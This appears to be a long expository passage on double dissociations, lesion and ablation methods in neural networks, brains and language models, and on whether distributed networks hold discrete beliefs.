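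### Two lesions in a reading network

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examines a double dissociation between concrete words, such as "tent", and abstract words, such as "plea". The human evidence came from two patients with deep dyslexia, a disorder that causes errors of meaning in reading, such as reading "forest" as "tree". CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Their results pass Shallice's crossover test because CAV did better on abstract words and PW did better on concrete ones.

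The network pronounced words by way of their meanings. According to *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005), 32 letter units fed 10 hidden units, which fed 98 semantic units, each standing for one feature of meaning. Another 10 hidden units led from there to 61 units for speech sounds. The semantic units also exchanged signals with 10 "clean-up" units, which pulled a rough pattern toward the nearest meaning the network had learned. The sound units had a similar clean-up loop. The network learned 40 words, some concrete and some abstract, and the concrete words had a higher proportion of active semantic features.

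Removing connections from the letters to the hidden units mainly damaged the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the semantic clean-up units mainly damaged the reading of concrete words. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, attribute this difference to the number of features each kind of word has. A concrete word has many features that can support one another, so it makes more use of the loop through the clean-up units and can recover from a degraded signal. An abstract word has few, so it depends more on the direct path from the letters. Both kinds of word use both pathways, so neither pathway is a module for one kind of word.

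Damage to a pathway didn't always produce its characteristic deficit. As Malharin and colleagues describe Plaut's results, random damage to either pathway usually produced that pathway's typical deficit, but it could leave a network worse at abstract words or worse at concrete ones. They then tried a simpler network with no hidden units, in which 51 letter units connected directly to 113 interconnected semantic units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections of one type. Damage to the direct connections usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies showed the opposite. Damage to the connections among the semantic units disproportionately hurt only concrete words.

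This newer study used a lax standard for the opposite deficit. Malharin and colleagues counted a network as showing it if its error was larger for concrete than for abstract words, without requiring the difference to be significant or testing for a crossover between pairs of networks. Their average results are more convincing than their exceptional cases, and the averages support Plaut's explanation that the two sets of connections contribute differently to concrete and abstract words.

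Bullinaria is skeptical that double dissociations occur without modules, but he sees no real conflict between that view and Plaut's result. The two lesions hit parts that do different jobs, and he thinks the only disagreement is whether to call those parts modules, a word he would prefer everyone to stop using. Settling that disagreement would not prevent the mistake Plaut warned against, which is misidentifying what the parts are for. The double dissociation correctly indicates that the pathways differ, but a researcher who labeled one "abstract words" and the other "concrete words" would still be wrong about both, and would probably be surprised by an abstract word with many features.

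McClelland and Lupyan take the point further with a network that forms the past tense of English verbs. Undamaged, it got every verb right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. In another version, they left the connections intact but hid the regular ending from the network 60% of the time during training, to imitate a child who can't hear it well. That version got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right. Each version did better than the other on one kind of verb, so the scores pass Shallice's test, but a search for two damaged places would fail because the deficit with regular verbs came from the training examples.

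### Large networks and lucky lesions

Bullinaria's skepticism comes from work with Nick Chater. In 1995 they reported that networks trained on regular and irregular items showed double dissociations only because the networks were too small. As the networks grew and spread their processing over more units, the double dissociations turned into single ones, in which regular items always survived better. It made little difference whether they removed units, removed connections, scaled down the weights or added random noise to them.

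This is partly because each output unit adds up contributions from many hidden units, and a single contribution can be larger than the total. If the only contributions that matter are 5 and −4, the total is 1, and removing the 5 changes it to −4. A single hidden unit then acts as a module in its own right, and losing it can damage performance on almost any kind of item. When Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units, many contributions in the smaller network were larger than their total, but very few were in the larger one. He estimates that avoiding the problem can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs.

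With that noise gone, items differ in how far they are from failing. Bullinaria counted an output as correct if its summed input was more than 2.2 in the right direction. Training on regular items repeatedly pushes the weights the same way, so their sums end up further past this threshold. An item with a sum of 4 fails once damage shrinks the sum to 55% of its original size, while an item with a sum of 10 doesn't fail until its sum shrinks to 22%. Frequent items have the same advantage over rare ones.

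The exception arises because regularity and frequency can have opposing effects, since irregular verbs tend to be common. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When each irregular item appeared about 30 times as often as a regular one, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. Removing units and removing connections acted at different rates, so he could choose two lesions that produced a true crossover in a fully distributed network. He thinks such a balance could occur in real language, since irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often. The 1995 conclusion therefore holds only when researchers control for factors like frequency.

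Size alone may not protect a language model from the problem either. Each part's contribution to a particular decision must also be small, which was not true of the dominant head in PaliGemma 3B.

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, offer a different explanation, that double dissociations can arise by chance. They trained a network with 130 input, 200 hidden and 160 output units to form noun plurals and past tenses from 3,226 examples. They damaged one trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3% of its connections, and scored its performance on four groups of words relative to the undamaged network. Although the lesions were equally severe, the scores for each group varied widely, roughly along a skewed bell curve. Scores for different groups were only partly correlated, so some lesions hurt irregular nouns far more than regular verbs,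 and others did the reverse. Choosing one lesion from each extreme would produce a double dissociation.

Chance alone can produce large differences when researchers pick out the most extreme of many lesions. Suppose the difference between two scores averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,065 lesions, the most lopsided cases will typically show differences of about 32 points in each direction. Juola and Plunkett compare this with a neurologist's experience in an emergency ward, where most patients have an uninteresting mixture of symptoms and only the rare cases end up in journals.

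Some of the scatter in Juola and Plunkett's results comes from small word counts. There were only 26 irregular nouns, and the intact network got 20 of them right, so each word gained or lost moved the score by five points. Small counts don't explain all of it, because pairs of lesions with opposite effects also turned up between regular nouns and regular verbs, with 2,254 and 824 words. The comparison between regular and irregular verbs, which mattered most to theories of language, was less favorable to their case. Few lesions spared the irregular verbs while badly damaging the regular ones, which is the asymmetry that Bullinaria and Chater would predict. Bullinaria's arithmetic also suggests that the scatter should shrink in a larger network, where each lost connection matters less, but Juola and Plunkett used only one size.

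They also found that damage sometimes raised a score above that of the intact network, because it removed something that had been causing errors. Shallice's crossover test assumes that this doesn't happen. If it does happen in a network, even a crossover could come from different amounts of damage to one system.

### Evidence rather than proof

Teuber described a double dissociation as what was needed for "conclusive proof" that a part of the brain has a specific function. Critics have refuted that claim by showing that a network without modules can produce a double dissociation. Davies replies that cognitive neuropsychology never depended on conclusive proof, since no science deduces its theories from its data. A double dissociation supports separate modules when they explain it better than rival theories do. On this view, Plaut and the other network modelers added rival explanations, which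 makes the comparison harder but doesn't invalidate the method.

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, is more skeptical that double dissociations reveal separate systems. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, while another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Someone who knew no anatomy might infer two digestive systems, when there is only one, with small chemical differences late in the process. His example of back-up strategies is the most useful for networks. A person with an injured right hand can't write on a blackboard but can pick fruit with the left. A person with injured legs can't pick fruit but can write while sitting. A healthy person uses the legs and the right hand for both tasks. The double dissociation arises only because the left hand can replace the right when picking fruit, and sitting can replace standing when writing.

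Chater still thinks that even a single deficit can be strong evidence if whole classes of theories can't reproduce it. A patient, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Bullinaria reports that networks with a single route from spelling to sound never developed this deficit when he damaged them, although they readily developed the opposite problem with irregular words. WB's case is therefore a problem for single-route theories whether or not another patient shows the reverse pattern, much as KF's was for the old theory of memory. In practice, Chater and Davies would both ask what else could have produced the deficit, and neither would accept a general rule for inferring modules from a double dissociation.

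### The rule for ablations

When an ablation impairs one task and spares another, researchers can conclude that the impaired task depended on the ablated part, in that model and on those prompts, but not that the spared task doesn't use the part. Suppose an ablation reduces the model's lead for the right answer by 1.0 in every case. The model will then fail most of a task with typical leads of 0.5 but make no errors on a task with leads of 3.0. This looks like a perfect single dissociation, even though the part contributes equally to both tasks. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing the changes in the leads, or by choosing prompts on which the two tasks start with similar leads. They also need random ablations of similar overall severity to measure how unevenly the two tasks can be impaired by chance.

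Two ablations with opposite effects support a stronger conclusion if performance on task I is better after ablation 1 than after ablation 2, and the reverse holds for task II (the crossover test). A difference in difficulty between the tasks then can't explain the results alone, at least if further damage never improves performance. The two parts probably contribute differently to the two tasks. Naming the parts after the tasks needs more evidence, because they may respond to some other difference between the tasks, just as the words Plaut used differed in their number of features. If ablating some heads impairs refusals of dangerous requests and ablating others impairs answers to harmless ones, the heads might be responding to the wording or length of the requests. A researcher can check this with requests that have only one of the two properties, such as harmless requests in alarming language.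 The researcher should also choose the pair of ablations in advance or retest it on new prompts, since the most lopsided pair out of hundreds will look impressive even if the result is due to chance.

Ablations that show no selective deficit support very little. If both tasks get worse, they may share a mechanism, or the ablation may have removed two separate mechanisms in the same layer, just as a stroke can destroy neighboring areas with unrelated functions. If neither task gets worse, the part may be idle, it may be one of many small contributors, or it may have a substitute. To make a good case that a part plays no role in a decision, a researcher would have to show that removing it leaves the lead unchanged, even on prompts where the model is nearly undecided and even when the likely substitutes are also removed.

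## How the rest of the system reacts when a part is removed

When a researcher ablates a component, the change in behavior depends on both what the component did and how the rest of the system responds to losing it. Other parts may compensate, so a component that normally produces the behavior appears uninvolved. Or the loss may disrupt healthy parts that did not need any information from the missing component, so it appears responsible for what they do. Neuroscientists have found both errors in animals, where they can silence a brain area temporarily, destroy it permanently, and compare the results.

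### Skills that survive a lesion but not a silencing

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. In earlier work, rats that had lost motor cortex still had this skill when they returned to the task 5 to 10 days later. Otchy and colleagues injected the motor cortex of five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. The rats became much worse at the task, although the drug directly affected a far smaller volume than the lesions had destroyed. One rat went through both procedures. It did badly on the lowest dose of the drug, but 10 days after a lesion it performed as well as before. It had not practiced in between, so relearning cannot explain the recovery.

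In zebra finches, a small brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area thought to time the bird's song. Five birds sang almost normally two days after Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain. When muscimol silenced Nif in five others, they produced something like the unstructured babble of young birds, with about the same range of syllable lengths as birds without HVC. Muscimol injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

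Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. HVC's activity dropped at once, and its background firing recovered over several hours. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing had recovered by the third. These figures come from only the four of eleven birds that lost more than 80% of Nif. Across birds, larger lesions disturbed HVC more. In a simulation, neurons that adjusted their own excitability after losing input recovered in a similar way.

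Otchy and colleagues call a circuit permissive if a behavior needs the circuit to be active at the time but doesn't depend on it for essential information. An instructive circuit supplies information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. Nif appears to be permissive for a song the bird already knows, but it is instructive when a young bird learns to imitate one.

An ablated language model stays in the state of a finch whose Nif has just gone silent, because its weights are fixed and nothing readjusts. A component that only supplies a steady background signal can therefore keep looking essential. A researcher could imitate the recovery period by briefly training the ablated model on text unrelated to the task. If the ability came back, the component was probably permissive, although the training might also have built a substitute.

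The number of connections is a poor guide to how far a disturbance will spread. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* reports that silencing a premotor area on one side of a mouse's brain has little effect on the other side, even though the two sides have abundant connections. Silencing the thalamus, however, makes cortical activity collapse. Nearby effects are also hard to predict. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* describes mixed responses around a silenced patch of cortex.

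### A plan with a backup copy

That premotor area shows compensation clearly. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) recorded from it in mice that judged the position of a pole and had to wait before responding (*Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*). During the wait, activity in both hemispheres predicts the coming movement. The activity specific to the planned movement quickly returned after they briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere with light, but not after they silenced it in both. In other mice they cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers between the hemispheres, and each hemisphere could still maintain the activity alone. Their released data cover 19 mice, 12 with recordings during silencing and 7 with the cut.

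*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to show how several interventions can distinguish between explanations that a single intervention cannot. If the plan existed only in one hemisphere, it should not have come back after that hemisphere was disturbed. If it needed both hemispheres, cutting the connection between them should have destroyed it. The remaining explanation is that each hemisphere can hold the plan and restore it in the other. A researcher who had silenced only one side might have concluded that the area was not needed.

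Slower recovery can follow the same pattern. In *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions*, a preliminary study of macaques, performance improved about eight weeks after a frontal lesion in one hemisphere but recovered only weakly after a second lesion in the other.

### A strong signal with a weak effect

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested whether activity that tracks a decision also causes it. Two monkeys watched a moving pattern and reported its overall direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity builds up as evidence accumulates, and then silenced each area with muscimol.

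Choice probability measures how well a neuron's firing predicts the animal's choice when the stimulus stays the same. A value of 0.5 means the prediction is no better than chance. Sensitivity is how sharply the choices depend on the strength of the motion.

| | MT | LIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

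The monkeys could therefore perform the task without LIP, even though it was the area that better predicted their choices. The drug was working in LIP, since monkeys free to choose either of two remembered targets chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues found no change in performance within or across sessions that suggested other areas were compensating. Silencing LIP also had no clear effect when both targets were on the affected side, where the other hemisphere should have been less able to help. They acknowledged that other areas might compensate too quickly for these checks to detect.

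In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP in four monkeys and analyzed the first 100 trials separately. All four became less likely to choose the target on the affected side. In sessions with a clear bias, they initially got only about 60% of trials right when that target was correct, compared with 80% to 100% for the other one. In most sessions the bias had nearly disappeared by 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. Averaging over a long session could therefore easily hide it. The bias also weakened from session to session in the three monkeys given muscimol.

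Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced too few of the relevant neurons, and that their conspicuous moving pattern gave the monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is weaker because Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with the moving dots used in earlier studies. The newer results show a bias toward one side, but the effect on sensitivity was inconsistent between monkeys, so they don't establish that LIP computes the decision. LIP can influence the choice, but other areas seem able to make the choice without it.

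### Self-repair in language models

A model with fixed weights can't learn to compensate for a removed part over repeated trials, so any compensation has to come from how its later components already respond to altered input. McGrath and colleagues described this kind of self-repair in 2023 and called it the "Hydra effect". Rushing and Nanda studied it further in 2024, and Hu and colleagues cite them for the finding that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs.

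Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the head's output adds to the answer's lead when everything after it stays fixed. The total effect is how far the lead falls when the head is removed and later components can change in response. If a head adds 1.0 directly but removing it lowers the lead by only 0.6, later components have made up the other 0.4.

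The missing 0.4 could instead come from a later MLP that subtracts 40% of whatever lead reaches it. With the head in place, the MLP reduces a lead of 3.0 to 1.8. Without the head, it reduces a lead of 2.0 to 1.2. The final lead drops by 0.6 instead of 1.0, even though no component has replaced the head. A true backup would be a second head that writes the answer only when the answer is missing from the residual stream. A researcher who ablates only the first head and measures only the final lead can't distinguish the two cases.

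Normalization can produce a similar effect. Before a layer or the output matrix uses the residual stream, a transformer divides the vector by a measure of its overall size. For example, a final vector of (6, 8), where the first number is A's lead over B and the second is unrelated, has a length of 10, so the lead after division is 0.6. Removing a head that contributed (3, 0) leaves (3, 8), with a length of about 8.5. The lead becomes 0.35 instead of the 0.30 that the old divisor would have given, so the rescaling undoes about a sixth of the loss. If the head had instead contributed (3, 4), half of the vector, removing it would leave (3, 4), with a length of 5. The lead would still be 0.6, and the ablation would show no effect.

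The last normalization multiplies all the scores by the same factor, apart from any constant terms. It can make a drop in the lead look smaller, but it can't restore the original choice by changing which token scores highest. Rescaling in earlier layers can restore it, because later components don't respond in proportion to their input. Both the change in the lead and the share of choices that change are therefore worth reporting.

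### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Researchers also have to decide what to put in place of the output they remove. Using zero can give misleading results, because a component may never produce zero in normal use. Suppose one number in its output always lies between 9 and 11, and the later layers adapted during training to a value near 10. Setting that number to zero changes it by about 10, while it normally varies from its average by at most 1. If the model then fails, the cause may be the loss of the constant 10 rather than the loss of the information in that variation. In the terms Otchy and colleagues use, the constant 10 is permissive.

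Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a drop in performance after zero ablation may mean that the unit was important, or only that removing it put the model in an unfamiliar state. They consider replacing an activation with its mean less harmful, but this can still cause the same problem. For example, if an activation is always either −5 or 5, its mean is 0, a value that never occurs. They prefer activation patching, which replaces the activation with one from another prompt and is often called resampling when the researcher draws that prompt at random.

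| Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | The whole output, including any constant part | Later layers may receive values they never met in training |
| Mean over many prompts | Whatever varies between prompts | The mean may itself be a value that never occurs |
| Activation from another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | The result depends on the other prompt |

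A real activation can still be out of place when it is moved into another run. For example, an attention head's output from a French text may combine unusually with the rest of an English run. The replacement may also remove nothing that matters if the other prompt leads to the same decision. Averaging the results over many prompts helps with this, but averaging the activations first would turn the method back into mean ablation.

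Comparing methods can also show what a component contributes. If zeroing it destroys the decision but the other two replacements have little effect, later layers probably depend on the constant part of its output, and it probably doesn't carry the information that determines which option is chosen.

### Outlier neurons and the "language network"

Hanna and colleagues raise this objection to claims that language models contain a counterpart of the brain's language network, a set of regions that respond to language but not to activities such as mathematics. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Setting those neurons to zero damaged the model, and their activity predicted brain recordings better than the activity of random neurons did.

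Hanna and colleagues offer another explanation. Some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a search for large differences tends to pick them out. A 2% change in a neuron with a typical value of 100 gives a difference of 2, while a neuron with a typical value of 5 has to change by 40% to match it. These outlier neurons are also unusually fragile, since storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Zeroing them could therefore damage language even if they have no special connection to it.

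The argument relies on other researchers' measurements of outliers, so it shows only how the result could have arisen. It does show a weakness in the usual random control. A few neurons chosen at random will seldom include an outlier, so the control lesion is much milder even though it removes the same number of neurons. A fairer control would remove neurons with equally large activations.

Hanna and colleagues preferred to look for circuits, small sets of connections between components that can perform a task when the researcher replaces everything outside them with activations from a contrasting prompt. They compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested linguistic form, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The others tested uses of language such as recalling a capital city or tracking objects in boxes. They enlarged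 each circuit until it recovered at least 85% of the model's performance, measured as

(circuit's score − score on the contrasting prompt) / (full model's score − score on the contrasting prompt)

For each pair of tasks, they then divided the number of connections shared by both circuits by the number in either. The median was 0.15 for two formal tasks and 0.11 for one formal and one functional task, so the formal tasks did not share a distinct network. But both medians were well above the score of about 0.01 expected by chance for two random circuits, each with 2% of a model's connections.

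A different test gave more support to the division. Circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, and the reverse held for functional circuits. The results may differ because overlap counts every connection equally, while performance depends mostly on the important ones, which two circuits can share even if they have few connections in common. A claim that two abilities are separate in a model should therefore specify whether separation was measured by overlap or by performance.

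### Damaged models and human aphasia

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, made 2,528 lesions in five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion parameters. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix, in either the attention heads or the MLP of a single layer. The damaged models answered 20 prompts, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the 112,426 responses for 21 symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 human texts the same way, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

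MLP and attention lesions caused similar amounts of damage, with at least one symptom appearing in 59.4% of responses after MLP lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. The kinds of symptoms differed more clearly. MLP lesions led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention lesions had relatively more effect on fluency and the sound structure of words. This difference was small, but it recurred in all three families and in comparisons between lesions with similar numbers of symptoms. The distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.73 percentage points across all symptoms together, so a typical single symptom differed by less than one point. Removing whole matrices increased the distance to 8.05 points.

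The symptoms also depended on the position of the lesion. Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, while problems with fluency and sound structure peaked about 60% of the way through the model. Beyond about 70%, single lesions had almost no effect on the symptoms.

The damaged models did not closely resemble people with aphasia. Meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human texts but only 14.4% of the model outputs, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the model outputs. In a smaller sample with symptoms labeled by speech-language pathologists, 50 of 306 human texts matched the template for a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. Some of the repetition comes from always choosing the highest-scoring next token, which encourages loops. Repetition may also be a common way for a disturbed model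 to fail, whatever function it has lost. Roll and colleagues therefore treat their results as a stress test, not as a description of what each component normally does.

Replacing weights with their mean instead of zero gave similar results, but this is a weak check because the weights in a matrix usually average close to zero, which makes the two lesions nearly the same. Replacing a component's activations with their mean would have been a more independent check.

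Larger models were harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a matrix from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and removing pairs had little effect. When Roll and colleagues zeroed a quarter of the weights in one type of MLP matrix across several layers, 41% of responses had repetition loops, compared with 2% after the same damage to one type of attention matrix. Self-repair could explain why the single lesions caused no detectable symptoms, but so could many small contributions that add up, as in the example of the ten heads, and the symptom rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

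### Telling damage from function

Random lesions are a useful control only if they match the real lesion in activation size and depth as well as in the number of parts. The outlier neurons show why activation size matters, and the results of Roll and colleagues show why depth matters. If a researcher ablates an early component and draws the random controls from the whole network, many of them will be in late layers, where damage has little effect. The early component may then look special only because it comes early.

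Ablating components together can reveal compensation. Suppose ablating head A lowers the lead by 0.2, ablating head B lowers it by 0.1, and ablating both lowers it by 2.0. If the heads contributed separately, ablating both would have lowered it by only 0.3, so each was probably compensating for the loss of the other. There are too many combinations to test them all, since even Gemma 3 4B, with 306 components, has 46,665 pairs. A better plan is to ablate one component, record which later components' outputs change most, and include those in the next ablation. Being able to record these changes is an advantage over work on brains, where researchers rarely measure the indirect effects of silencing an area.

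Even with these controls, an ablation may show only that changing a component changes the behavior, which Hu and colleagues call causal relevance. It may not identify the component's causal role, the operation it performs, because components with many different roles can produce the same loss when removed. They recommend stating the supposed operation in advance and predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, and which quantities it should leave unchanged.

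Ma and Rui replaced the activations of the rhyme heads in Gemma-3-27B with those from a couplet with another rhyme, and the model often completed the line with that rhyme. A component that supplies only a constant background could not have this effect, because its output would be the same for both couplets. Ablating the heads could not have ruled out this possibility, because spoiled rhymes might mean either that the heads carry the rhyme word or that they only keep later layers in a workable state.

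## Whether a distributed network holds separate states to change

An edit aimed at one decision assumes that the network has a state for that decision that can be changed on its own. The five rhyme heads in Gemma-3-27B wrote such a state. But a network could mix what it has learned so thoroughly that no state corresponds to a single belief, goal or choice. Psychologists and philosophers debated this possibility long before language models existed, mostly using networks of a few dozen units.

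The problem goes back to Karl Lashley, whose rats forgot a complex maze whichever part of the cortex he damaged. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded in 1950, after 33 years of work on memory, that memories are spread within functional areas of the cortex rather than stored in separate locations, and that a memory is not an isolated connection between an input and an output. He could hardly imagine a mechanism that would fit his evidence. The encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* quotes him as saying that "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible", although he granted that learning sometimes happens.

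### Many memories in the same connections

Distributed representation supplies the kind of mechanism Lashley lacked. The networks that Hinton and colleagues describe store only connection strengths, which can re-create a memory's pattern from part of it. While the memory is not in use, its pattern does not exist anywhere in the network. Each connection helps store many patterns, so no pattern has its own location.

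Even when two memories share the same weights, it can be possible to erase one without changing the other. Suppose a network's response is a weighted sum of two inputs, and it should respond with 4 to cue A, which is (1, 1), and with 2 to cue B, which is (1, −1). The weights (3, 1) produce both responses, since 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. Both memories depend on both weights, so setting either weight to zero makes both responses wrong. But (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which stores the response to cue A, and (1, −1), which stores the response to cue B. Subtracting (1, −1) leaves the weights (2, 2), which still give 4 for cue A but now give 0 for cue B.

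This works because the cues are perpendicular. Hinton and colleagues point out that perpendicular patterns prevent interference between stored items, but also prevent the network from generalizing from one item to similar ones.

They also built a larger example that linked 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings. It had 30 letter units, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for features of meaning. Each intermediate unit contributed to many words, and after long training the network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically made several words slightly less reliable instead of wiping out one word, a pattern called graceful degradation. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of another word. A damaged network can therefore produce a valid meaning for the wrong word, which is one reason to count only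 changes to the intended target.

It may seem odd that units shared by so many words can pick out one. In a simplified version of the scheme, each intermediate unit responds to a set of w words and supports every feature that any of those words has. A feature turns on only if all u active units support it. If a fraction p of all words have a given feature, the chance that it turns on wrongly is

(1 − (1 − p)^(w − 1))^u

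Suppose a network stores word meanings in units that each respond to a set of 20 words, and each word activates 10 units. If a given feature of meaning belongs to any one word with probability 0.01, the chance that a word wrongly activates a feature it lacks is about 1 in 40 million. The network can represent a word's meaning precisely even though no unit stands for that word alone.

When a network stores items in shared connections, removing one by general damage may be temporary, because later training on unrelated items can bring it back. Hinton and colleagues added noise to every connection of the intermediate units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network. The few words they left out of the retraining also recovered substantially, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the other words.

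### From missing parts to missing beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew the much more radical conclusion that if networks of a certain kind are the right theory of human memory, people do not have beliefs. They did not claim that these networks were the right theory. Denying that beliefs exist is a form of eliminativism, the view that the things some theory refers to do not exist.

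Ramsey and colleagues start from how people ordinarily explain one another. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and have forgotten nothing else. Alice may want to go to her office both to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, while only one of these desires actually makes her go. Ordinary explanation therefore treats beliefs and desires as functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and one can cause an action while another plays no part in it. They use the name "propositional modularity" for this discreteness together with the assumptions that such states have meanings and cause behavior.

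The next step is to show that some networks have no such states. Ramsey and colleagues restrict this claim to networks that store information across many weights, have hidden units with no clear individual meaning, and serve as theories of thought itself rather than as implementations of a more abstract theory. Hinton and colleagues wanted people to see distributed representations as a way of implementing abstract schemes such as semantic networks, though one with new properties. The argument doesn't apply to networks understood that way.

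Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It also judged "Cats have legs" correctly, which was not among the 16. They then trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and they found no part of B that held the extra statement. They thought it made no sense to ask whether the stored statement about eggs had played a role in any particular answer.

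Even if a network has no separate part for each belief, it does not follow that beliefs don't exist, because a false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not conclude that there were none. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, was unreal, because nothing in the new chemistry was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would be rejected in the same way as phlogiston, but they admit that this is a judgment call.

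The comparison of the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks because it lacks a control, such as a third network that learned the original 16 statements from different starting weights. That network would probably also differ from network A in many places, and those differences could not represent an extra belief.

Their example also has a loophole. The input code uses eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. The code for "eggs" is 11001000, while the codes for the other seven properties all begin with 00. Two input units are therefore active for "Fish have eggs" and for none of the other statements. Eight connections lead from them to the hidden units. Adjusting only those eight could give the hidden units the same total input as for "Fish have fins", so that Network A would classify the new statement as true and its other 16 answers would stay exactly the same. Changing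 the same eight connections would be enough to remove the statement from Network B. This does not show that beliefs in general are separate states, because the other 16 statements share all their input units. Even the eight connections do not quite hold a belief about fish, since changing them would also affect the answer to "Cats have eggs".

### Replies that look for discreteness elsewhere

Bogdan (2015) challenges the starting point, arguing that ordinary psychology is not committed to any architecture of the mind, so no discovery about architecture could refute it. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes the related point that failing to vindicate a common-sense idea does not disprove it, just as quantum physics does not show that there are no tables. These replies may justify keeping the word "belief", but they do not identify a state that an experimenter could act on. Other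 critics have tried to find such a state.

The obvious candidate for a separate state is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. For "Dogs have fur", Network A's four hidden units had the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, a point in four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues object that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern lasts only as long as its input, and a network has only one at a time. Most people, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, without thinking about it today. This is a good objection when applied to memory, but it has little force for a decision such as which tool to call, because that decision is also a passing state.

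A network with only one pattern at a time can still have several distinguishable states, because one vector can vary along many directions. Andy Clark argued that a higher-level description of a network, such as one that groups its activation patterns by similarity, can reveal states that a list of units and weights does not show. He named his position "dog-legged realism", and Stich called it a clever proposal but disagreed with it. Ramsey and colleagues said that the weights of all networks with the same belief have no property in common, and that networks which accept "Dogs have fur" form a chaotic collection, not a natural kind. Paul Smolensky later looked for such a property.

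All the networks without hidden units that accept a given statement lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights. Such a network accepts the statement whenever w·x + b is above some threshold, where x is the input code for the statement, w the weights and b the bias. With hidden units there is still a boundary, but it is curved. It is less clear whether being on the same side counts as sharing a belief, since the boundary is defined by the same answer it is supposed to explain.

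Another reply is that a lasting belief is a disposition of the network to produce a certain pattern when given a certain input, just as sugar is disposed to dissolve even while dry. Ramsey and colleagues object that these dispositions can't be active separately. Suppose Inspector Clouseau infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief that the village hotel is closed, his belief that the morning train no longer runs, or both. They say that if a network uses all its weights for every answer, there is no fact about which of these beliefs it relied on.

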